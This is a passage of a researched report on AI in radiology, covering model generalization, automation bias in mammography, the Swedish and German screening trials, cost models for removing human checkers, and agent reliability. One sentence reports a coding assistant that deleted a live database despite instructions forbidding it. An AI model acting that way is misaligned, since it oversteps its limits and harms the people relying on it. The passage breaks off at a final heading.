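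Report drafting did best, but only 24 per cent of the departments using it noticed a reduction. Rad AI, an American company whose software writes the conclusions of reports, claims to save radiologists close to an hour per shift. Heads of department may overlook small savings, and installing and monitoring software also takes staff time. Still, if most of them noticed no difference, AI can't have replaced much of their radiologists' labour by 2025. The decade since Hinton's remark has therefore been a poor test of what happens to radiologists when software saves them a lot of time.

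### How much of the work is reading images

The 2012 study that found radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time reading images covered only staff at three hospitals, and some evidence supports the objection that many radiologists elsewhere do little besides read images. Interventional work is one of the main alternatives to reading, and Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that the share of American radiologists who did none rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023. Those radiologists may still teach, supervise examinations and advise other doctors, so the figure doesn't show that half the occupation only reads scans.

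Remote reading has also become a large business. In 2025, British hospitals paid £241 million to private teleradiology companies, whose doctors interpret scans remotely. The cost of this outsourcing has doubled since 2021. Jeff Chang, who co-founded Rad AI, spent ten years as an emergency radiologist reading 150 to 200 imaging studies a night. Over a ten-hour shift, that would be one every three or four minutes, which would leave little time for other work.

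The 36 per cent figure is probably too low for radiologists as a whole today. If their hours and the time they spend on each scan had stayed the same, a 25 per cent rise in caseload would lift the reading share from 36 to 45 per cent. Faster software and longer shifts would reduce that effect. The share also varies widely between jobs. A radiologist who reads scans remotely would lose nearly all of the job if machines took over the reading, so any displacement would most likely start in teleradiology.

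### What the headcount can and can't prove

The number of radiologists is a poor measure of the demand for them. Radiologists need years of training and a licence, so when there is a shortage, the number at work depends on how many people trained several years earlier. Demand can fall a long way during a shortage before any radiologist loses a job.

The British shortage of radiologists is large enough to hide a substantial fall in demand for them. A shortfall of 2,313 consultants, or 32 per cent, implies a need for about 7,200 and a workforce of about 4,900. If AI cut the work by a quarter, the country would need about 5,400 and would still be 500 short. Every radiologist would keep a job, and the total would go on rising as trainees qualified, so AI's effect would not be visible from the headcount alone.

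A hidden fall in demand should have led to shorter queues, fewer advertised jobs, less outsourcing or lower pay. So far these indicators have moved the other way. American queues lengthened up to 2024, pay rose in 2025, and British spending on outsourcing reached a record the same year. The limit on supply is a good reason not to treat the headcount as proof, but it doesn't make the forecast right, because demand for radiologists seems to have grown faster than their numbers.

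Annual income is an imperfect sign of how scarce radiologists are. Chang says that the payment for each study keeps falling while the number of studies rises, so a radiologist can earn more by reading more studies. Earnings per hour, or per scan of a given complexity, would be a better sign.

AI may have saved some labour even though demand grew. Americans have been getting older, and more of them have health insurance than before the Affordable Care Act. In Britain, new clinical guidelines often call for additional scans, and the Royal College of Radiologists complains that doctors order too many that don't help the patient. These pressures would have raised the number of scans with or without AI. Software could have saved a tenth of radiologists' time while the queues kept growing, only more slowly than they otherwise would have.

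Comparing departments would help to separate the explanations. If AI saves labour, radiologists' hours per scan, queues and outsourcing should all fall in departments that adopt it, relative to similar departments that don't. Counting scans per person at a given age would test the effect of ageing. If 70-year-olds have no more scans each than 70-year-olds did ten years ago, an older population could explain much of the growth. If they have many more, doctors are ordering scans they would once have done without, and faster or cheaper reading may be part of the reason.

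Radiologists interpreted 72.1 per cent of Medicare patients' imaging in 2022, and other clinicians, especially cardiologists, interpreted the rest, AuntMinnie reports from another Neiman Institute study. In doctors' offices, the share read by practitioners who aren't physicians rose from 2.52 per cent in 2013 to 5.47 per cent in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Share of nonphysician practitioners' imaging interpretation doubles*. If AI makes it easier for these practitioners to read scans, radiologists could lose work even if no AI reads scans on its own. Any resulting fall in their numbers would be partly due to competition from other clinicians.

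The best early sign that AI was replacing radiologists would probably be newly qualified radiologists being unable to find posts, since hospitals can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. If queues kept growing at the same time, the most likely cause would be a lack of money, as with the British hiring freezes. AI would be a much more likely cause if queues shortened, scan volumes held up and hourly pay fell.

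## What trials of AI on medical scans found

Most British radiology departments that used AI to help interpret scans in 2025 noticed no effect on their workload, although models had been outscoring radiologists in published tests for eight years. To find out why, some researchers measured how much accuracy models lost at hospitals that had not supplied the training images. Others compared radiologists' decisions with and without the software. The early results were mostly discouraging, but recent trials in breast screening have gone much better.

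### CheXNet's narrow win

CheXNet, the 2017 pneumonia model, beat radiologists by less than its reputation suggests. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 chest X-rays. CheXNet's F1 score was 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly higher than the model.

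CheXNet and the radiologists all scored low, partly because the researchers had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. They scored CheXNet against the four radiologists' answers, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. The test therefore measured agreement rather than correctness, and radiologists often disagree about pneumonia because it can look like several other conditions on an X-ray.

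The test also left out the patient's history and a side view of the chest, which a radiologist would normally have. Up to 15 per cent of accurate diagnoses require the side view. People may also perform differently in a test than at work. Mousa cites a study of 27 radiologists and other mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients. If that holds more widely, beating radiologists in a test is weak evidence that AI would do better in a clinic.

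### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

A year later, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They scored the models by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A model trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.750 on new patients there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai in New York. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in the third system, in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to reveal a small drop.

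Training on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together raised the model's score on new patients from the two hospitals combined to 0.931, and the model scored 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading, because the same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The lower score in Indiana therefore doesn't show that the model did worse at a new hospital.

The model did so well on the mixture because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones did. Anyone who knew which hospital an X-ray came from could make a good guess about pneumonia without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would score 0.861. They also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from both hospitals. One clue was a metal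 token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right.

To check that the pneumonia models exploited this, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5 per cent of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who tested only at the original two hospitals would have picked the model that did worse in Indiana.

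Accuracy can drop even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 detection model on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied the training images and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

Other weaknesses come from how developers choose their images. According to Mousa, they usually keep only cases with an unambiguous diagnosis, confirmed by two or three experts or a laboratory result, and discard images that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle. This leaves the cases that doctors already find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they create bright streaks on the image. Such problems often wouldn't show up in regulators'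 files. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested on data from a single hospital.

The models also covered only part of radiologists' work. About 60 per cent of them dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of American imaging. A hospital could buy the best model for each and still need radiologists to read most of its scans without AI.

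### Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2018

Radiologists widely used software to help find cancer long before CheXNet. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious spots on mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening, and the radiologist decided whether each mark mattered. The FDA approved the first such program in 1998, after studies on selected images suggested that it would help radiologists find more cancers.

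Hospitals hardly used CAD until Medicare began paying extra for it. In 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. The extra payment was $17.14 per examination in 2002 and $19.13 in 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003), though Mousa gives a figure of $7. By 2008, 74 per cent of screening mammograms for Medicare patients involved CAD.

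Evidence from ordinary clinics came after the payments. Mousa describes a study of about 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 community clinics, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, biopsies rose by 20 per cent, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent.

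That study had weaknesses. The clinics were new to the software, they still used film, and only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) avoided most of these weaknesses by analysing 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with it and 87.3 per cent without it, and their specificity was almost the same either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

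The most worrying result concerned 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). They caught 89.6 per cent of cancers without CAD and 83.3 per cent with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that the software made some radiologists worse at detecting cancer.

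CAD's false alarms probably explain much of its failure. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic assumption, CAD would reveal one extra cancer in every 1,000 women screened, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who reject that many marks will probably reject some correct ones too. Mousa cites a review in which a second radiologist found more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back, whereas CAD found no more cancers and increased callbacks by 10 per cent.

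By 2015 CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year. Mousa writes that the extra payment ended in 2018, though this was partly a bookkeeping change. A 2016 notice from the insurer EmblemHealth shows that new mammogram codes absorbed the separate billing codes for CAD in January 2017, and Medicare replaced its own codes a year later. Medicare no longer paid extra for the use of CAD, but Radiology Business reports that merging the codes did not lower the total payment.

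### Why readers miss what the software misses

*Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, without enough checking. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a London experiment that showed how this bias might have affected radiologists using CAD. To study what people do when the software misses a cancer, the researchers gave 20 experienced mammogram readers 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. They deliberately included 20 cancer cases that CAD had failed to mark.

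The readers caught only 52 per cent of the cancers. To check whether the cases were hard, the researchers gave the same films, without CAD's marks, to 19 other readers. This second group caught 68 per cent, according to Mousa, or about five more of the 30 cancers. The gap was widest for cancers that CAD had missed, which suggests that the readers using CAD took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clean, even though they had been told to look at the films before the marks.

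The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in a clinic. All 20 readers had previously used the software on sets of scans where it missed about a third of the cancers. This time it missed two thirds, and the researchers designed the set so that readers would not notice the difference. They also recruited the second group later, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random.

In the larger trial that preceded the experiment, CAD had no net effect on detection. AuntMinnieEurope reports that a later analysis found CAD had improved some readings and worsened others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. Software can therefore change many individual decisions without changing the average.

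Automation complacency, as Knowable Magazine calls it, gets worse as software improves. Someone who works for months with a system that is nearly always right stops watching for the rare mistake. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. If a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95 per cent accurate, someone should discuss it with them. Kottler says the opposite also happens, when a radiologist sees the software make one silly mistake and starts ignoring its results.

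### When accurate advice doesn't help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested whether a better model would solve the problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists and a modern chest X-ray model. Their co-author Rajpurkar had led the work on CheXNet. The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. They estimated how likely each possible finding was.

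The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists' accuracy improved when they saw the patient's history but not when they saw the model's predictions. The predictions tended to improve accuracy when the model's confidence was high and to reduce it when the model's confidence was low.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with what an ideal reasoner would have concluded from the same information, and found two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was usually based on the same features of the image as their opinion.

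An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a patient has pneumonia, then sees a shadow and raises the probability to 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. The model's estimate is also 75 per cent. If the two estimates are based on unrelated evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds, giving 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But if the model's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability is still 75 per cent. A radiologist who doesn't know how much the evidence overlaps can't combine the two estimates correctly, however accurate the model is.

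Readers in the London experiment, unlike those here, trusted the software too much. The two results could both occur if people are bad at judging when the software has information they lack, since they may then ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

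### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Two large studies of breast screening have since had much better results, partly because they used the software for a different purpose. In the two countries where the studies took place, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Most of the women screened have no cancer, so much of the work is confirming that mammograms are normal.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. The software scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as CAD had done.

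The German study, PRAIM, used software from the Berlin company Vara, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two functions. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone opened them. For the most suspicious, it raised an alert only if the radiologist had finished reading the images and found nothing. The second function guards against the problem in the London experiment, because the radiologist can't take the lack of an alert into account when first reading the images.

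| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Who used AI | Decided at random | Radiologists chose, case by case |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI | 22 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, without AI | 20 (first 80,033 women) | 38.3 |
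| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Not compared |

The figures for cancers found and workload in MASAI come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the recall rates come from *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Most women recalled for more tests turn out not to have cancer.

Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. MASAI's final result therefore concerned *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. If AI had found only harmless extra cancers while missing dangerous ones, interval cancers should have increased. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due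 to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed only to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it did.

One radiologist with AI, or two for the riskiest cases, achieved a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without AI. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Computer-aided detection (CAD) never produced a similar improvement in ordinary use.

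The 44 per cent saving depends on the Swedish system, in which two radiologists normally read every mammogram. With AI, the average fell to about 1.12 readings, which implies that roughly seven in eight women had a single reader. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so American hospitals would have no second reading to drop. AI could still improve accuracy there, but it would not save nearly half the work unless some mammograms had no human reader.

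PRAIM is larger than MASAI but is weaker evidence, because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for cases tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, so difficult cases tended to end up in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After the correction, the difference in cancers found was larger, and radiologists recalled fewer women with AI than without. The correction held up in several checks, and MASAI also found more cancers with AI, but the size of the benefit in PRAIM depends on the statistical model.

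About 60% of the extra cancers found in PRAIM, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, the gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancers.

The software in PRAIM raised far fewer false alarms for each extra cancer found than the older CAD software. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and found 204 cancers as a result, so there were about ten unproductive alerts for each extra cancer. CAD made thousands of false marks for each extra cancer, although the two counts are not exactly comparable because CAD could put several marks on one mammogram.

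Radiologists also spent less time on examinations that the software had tagged as normal, averaging 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others. Some of that difference would exist without the tag, since normal mammograms are easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, reading work would have fallen by 56.7 per cent. The AI group would still have had 16.7 per cent more cancers found and 15 per cent fewer recalls than the comparison group.

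If radiologists had not read the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, they would have missed 20 cancers that they did find, or about one per 7,700 examinations. This is a calculation, since nobody tried that policy. Whether a health service should accept that many missed cancers depends on the consequences of each one and who is held responsible.

### General-purpose models

DAMO RADAR, the general model for abdominal CT that outscored most radiologists in a test, lost much less accuracy at other hospitals than the pneumonia models did. Its average AUC was 0.913 in internal tests and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its average AUC for 17 conditions was 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans, although the developers had not trained it specifically for that setting.

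Part of the improvement comes from how the model examines a scan. Earlier models learned from the whole abdomen at once and took shortcuts that obscured small abnormalities. The developers watched radiologists check one organ at a time, so they built RADAR to match each organ with the sentences about it in the report.

These tests used stored scans, however, and an average AUC is a poor guide to the number of false alarms. If a model checked for 146 conditions and wrongly flagged each in 5 per cent of people without it (a rate chosen for illustration), a healthy patient would get about seven false alarms. A radiologist would have to dismiss them all, as radiologists once dismissed CAD's marks. In the developers' own reading test, radiologists using RADAR worked faster and missed less, which is reassuring, but they were working under test conditions rather than in routine practice.

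Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at one of the hospitals that developed RADAR, worries that junior doctors write reports close to a senior doctor's standard with the software but fall back to a junior standard without it. Xiao wants them to read each scan before consulting the model, the same order that PRAIM used for its alerts. This order protects the doctor's judgement but reduces the time that the software could save.

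### Which explanations have weakened

The explanation that software can answer only one narrow question at a time has weakened the most. It was accurate for nearly the whole decade after Hinton's remark, but general models have made it out of date for abdominal CT. Models for other parts of the body may take longer to develop, especially where hospitals have fewer scans and reports to train them on.

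AI systems still perform worse in unfamiliar hospitals, though the problem is smaller than it was. In 115,973 stored examinations from Britain's National Health Service, Google's mammography system caught 54.1 per cent of cancers, while the first human reader caught 43.7 per cent. (Both figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later.) *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the researchers connected the system to 12 working clinics, the incoming images differed enough from the stored ones that they had to reset the score at which it flags a case. Hospitals can manage this fault if they keep monitoring the system, but they have to pay people to do it.

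The MASAI trial has largely refuted the claim that AI does not help radiologists in practice, at least for breast screening in which two readers check each scan. Breast screening suits software unusually well because radiologists have one main question to answer from standard images, and records later show which women had cancer. For most other scans, the evidence still consists of tests on stored images and the impressions of department heads.

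Newer software may not repeat the gain. Researchers in Norway compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, at 44.5 per cent compared with 45.0 per cent before. The software had become better at recognising cancers that radiologists already catch, which helps it replace a reader, but not at recognising the ones they miss.

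The difficulty of combining a person with a machine has eased least. As software becomes more accurate, its mistakes become rarer, and a bored radiologist is less likely to notice them. MASAI and PRAIM avoided part of this difficulty by using AI to direct radiologists' attention as well as to advise them. In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram. MASAI dropped the second reader for most women, but replacing a second reader is much easier than replacing the only one.

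## How reliable a machine must be to work without a checker

Whether an employer should remove the last person who checks a machine's work depends on how often the machine is wrong and what each mistake costs. *Reliability* is how often a machine gets the right result in actual use. A reliability of 99 per cent is more than enough for some tasks and far too low for others. The costs in the worked examples are illustrative.

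### A machine alone against a person alone

Suppose that a person costs $w$ per case and gives a wrong result in a share $e_p$ of cases, while a machine costs $m$ and gives a wrong result in a share $e_m$. Each wrong result costs $L$. This *error cost* includes harm, repair, legal damages and lost trust. On average a case costs $w + e_pL$ with the person and $m + e_mL$ with the machine, so the machine is cheaper when

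$$e_m < e_p + \frac{w-m}{L}$$

If a person costs $40 a case and a machine costs $2, the machine saves $38 a case. When an error costs $100, the machine is still cheaper if its error rate is less than 38 percentage points above the person's. When an error costs $100,000, the limit is 0.038 points, or about one extra error in 2,600 cases.

The margin approaches zero as errors get more expensive, but it never becomes negative. A high error cost therefore doesn't protect a person's job by itself. It means that the work should go to whichever of the two makes fewer mistakes, almost regardless of wages. (If courts or customers punish a machine's mistakes more heavily than a person's, the machine has to be clearly better.)

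*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) treats risk as a stronger barrier than this. It uses four language models to score 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the consequences of failure. An activity scores at most 0.3 on its automation index if failure could lead to serious litigation, and zero if failure could injure or kill someone. The paper reports that high-stakes care work resists automation, while data scientists score about 0.70. But the result for care work largely follows from the scoring rule. On cost alone, a machine that injured fewer people than the human worker did would be the better choice, so ruling it out requires some other basis, such as the law.

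Gao and Huang's survey of 31 experts is more informative. For activities on which the language models' risk ratings differed, experts in management, law and ethics gave ratings about 0.35 points higher than the models' on the five-point scale. People who have to answer for mistakes may put a higher value on $L$.

### What a checker is worth

Most employers have a third option, which is to let the machine do the case and pay a person to check it. The *verification cost*, $v$, is what it costs a person to check whether the machine's result is right. If the checker catches a share $d$ of the machine's errors, a checked case costs $m + v + (1-d)e_mL$. Dropping the checker pays only when

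$$e_m < \frac{v}{dL}$$

Suppose that a check costs $10, the checker catches 80 per cent of errors and each error costs $10,000. Dropping the checker then saves money only if the machine makes fewer than one error in 800 cases. By comparison, a person who costs $40 a case and is wrong in 2 per cent of cases would cost an average of $240 a case, including errors.

| Machine's error rate | Cost per case, machine alone | Cost per case, machine with checker | Cheapest option |
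|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,502 | $312 | Person alone ($240) |
| 5% | $502 | $112 | Machine with checker |
| 1% | $102 | $32 | Machine with checker |
| 0.1% | $12 | $14 | Machine alone |
| 0.01% | $3 | $12.20 | Machine alone |

In this example, the machine alone becomes cheaper than the person alone once its error rate falls below 2.38 per cent. The error rate must then fall to one-nineteenth of that level before removing the checker saves money. This is one reason a model can outscore radiologists for years without working alone.

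An employer can save most of the labour before the machine works alone. In the example, a $10 check replaces $40 of work, so if the number of cases stays the same, three quarters of the paid human work disappears even though a person still approves every result. Displacing workers this way requires checking to be much cheaper than doing the work. With medical scans it often isn't, because a radiologist who checks carefully has to read the scan.

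Checkers also tend to become less careful as machines improve, because of automation bias. If the checker in the example caught only 40 per cent of errors, dropping the check would save money once the machine's error rate fell to one in 400. Employers may then remove checkers because the checking has become poor, even if the machine has not improved.

The German breast-screening study provides a real case for applying the rule. If readers had skipped the examinations that the software tagged as normal, they would have missed about one cancer for every 7,700 of them. That figure is already the product of the software's error rate and the share of errors that readers catch, so dropping the readers would save money if a missed cancer cost less than 7,700 times as much as reading one examination. At an assumed $10 per examination, the break-even point is about $77,000. A late diagnosis can easily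 cost more than that, although the next screening round would catch some of these cancers in time.

### Work that is cheap or expensive to check

Checking takes far more time and effort for some tasks than for others. A programmer can run a set of automatic tests in seconds, whereas nobody may know for years whether a research director chose the right project. In mathematics, checking a proof written in a formal language takes almost no effort because a computer can do it, but a proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader. In October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

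*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy on this difference. In the model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating work, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Machines can safely take over work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify, while people keep the work that is hard to automate. The danger is in work that machines do cheaply but people can't afford to check. The paper points out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge almost immediately.

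They expect many firms to deploy machines without checking them because it will be profitable. The formula for dropping a checker gives two reasons to agree. First, if a check cost $100 instead of $10, a firm would save money by skipping it at one error in 80. Second, firms often don't bear the whole cost of their mistakes. If customers or the public bore four fifths of each $10,000 loss, the firm would save money by dropping the $10 check at one error in 160, even though society would be better off keeping it until the rate fell to one in 800.

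The weakest assumption in this theory is that verification must remain mostly human. A second AI model could do much of it. If it caught three quarters of the first model's errors before a person looked, the human check would stop being worth its cost once the first model was wrong in one case in 200, rather than one in 800. But this works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that models share blind spots, so an AI checker can create false confidence.

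### Letting the machine take the easy cases

In one common form of *partial automation*, an employer has the machine complete the cases where its estimated chance of error is low and send the rest to a person. A machine that is too unreliable to do all the work without a checker may still be reliable enough to do a large part of it.

Suppose that a machine handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, with the same costs as before. One error in 50 is far too many to drop the checker. But suppose the machine also gives each case a confidence score, and the 7,000 cases with the highest scores contain only 4 of the errors. The employer can leave those cases unchecked, because only one in 1,750 is wrong. Checking the other 3,000 and paying for the remaining errors costs $462,000, compared with $500,000 if people check everything. The employer saves only $38,000, but people check 70 per cent fewer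 cases.

Now suppose the scores are misleading and the 7,000 "sure" cases contain 100 of the errors. The same policy then costs $1.23 million, more than twice as much as checking everything. The employer might not find out for a long time, because nobody checks those cases.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the calibration and discrimination of a machine's confidence scores. A machine is well calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if its right answers get higher scores than its wrong ones. A machine that is right 98 per cent of the time and reports 98 per cent confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which cases to check.

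Somebody also has to check that the machine is that reliable when it is confident. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, a tester who sees no errors in *n* cases can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 800 therefore takes about 2,400 correct results in a row. Rabanser and colleagues cite much stricter limits in some industries: SIL 4, a safety standard for industrial equipment, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and a target in American aviation is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing for SIL 4 by the same rule would take 300,000 trials without an error, and nobody could test the aviation target this way.

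Partial automation may persist rather than give way to full automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that it is often the cheapest option in the long run, because accuracy becomes much more expensive as it nears 100 per cent. AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but each improvement takes a larger increase than the last.

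Suppose, for example, that a firm spends $1 million on a task over the life of a model, and that people must redo the 10 per cent of the work that the model gets wrong. Halving the error rate to 5 per cent saves $50,000 of labour, the next halving saves $25,000 and the one after that $12,500. If those halvings cost $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, the firm should pay only for the first. But if a supplier spreads the development costs over 100 such firms, all three are worth buying, and the error rate falls to 1.25 per cent.

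Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts to establish how accurately each task must be done. For firms acting alone, automation was worth paying for in tasks that account for about 11 per cent of the wages paid for such work, and most of that saving came from partial automation. The share rises sharply when one supplier serves the whole economy. The 11 per cent figure covers only computer vision, and it depends on firms having to pay to train models further to reach the accuracy they need. General models that are accurate enough without further training would raise it.

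Splitting the work between machine and person also means that a drop in the machine's accuracy can leave people with more cases than they can review. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) mathematically models a machine that sends its riskiest cases to a fixed team of experts and sometimes becomes less accurate because the incoming cases have changed. For example, a system that gets 1,000 cases a day might send 100 to reviewers who can handle 120. If drift doubles the number of doubtful cases to 200, the queue grows by 80 a day and reaches 800 after ten days.

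Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy sends the experts more cases when the machine becomes less reliable, but fewer when the queue gets long. The two rules conflict when both happen at once. Past a certain combination of workload and drift in the machine's reliability, no policy can both keep the system safe and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. Their result is theoretical, but it implies that an employer who cuts the number of reviewers to match a good month has no protection in a bad one. Hospitals already short of radiologists would have little spare capacity.

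### How errors add up over a long task

Much office work consists of long chains of steps, and a single mistake can spoil the whole result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. A small improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore make a long task much more likely to succeed. A task of fifty steps succeeds 61 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and 95 per cent of the time if each is 99.9 per cent reliable.

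*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measured this effect in AI agents. It divided long computing tasks into segments and recorded where each agent failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the six models, passed 74 per cent. The gap widened over six segments, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passing all six in 47 per cent of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 16 per cent.

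The simple formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can recover from its errors. If each step goes wrong 1 per cent of the time and the agent repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 61 to 95 per cent. To recover, the agent must notice the error, which is easy when a program fails a test but hard when a report contains a plausible false number. The error must also be reversible. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

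The formula can also be too optimistic, because steps may get harder when they are part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this in four experiments where two openly available models did the same opening steps as part of either a short task or one twice as long. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task every time, and the longer lists of data in the instructions seemed to be the largest cause. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that an agent's risk of failure increases as it works, and advises companies to plan for less reliability than the formula predicts.

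### How reliable agents are now

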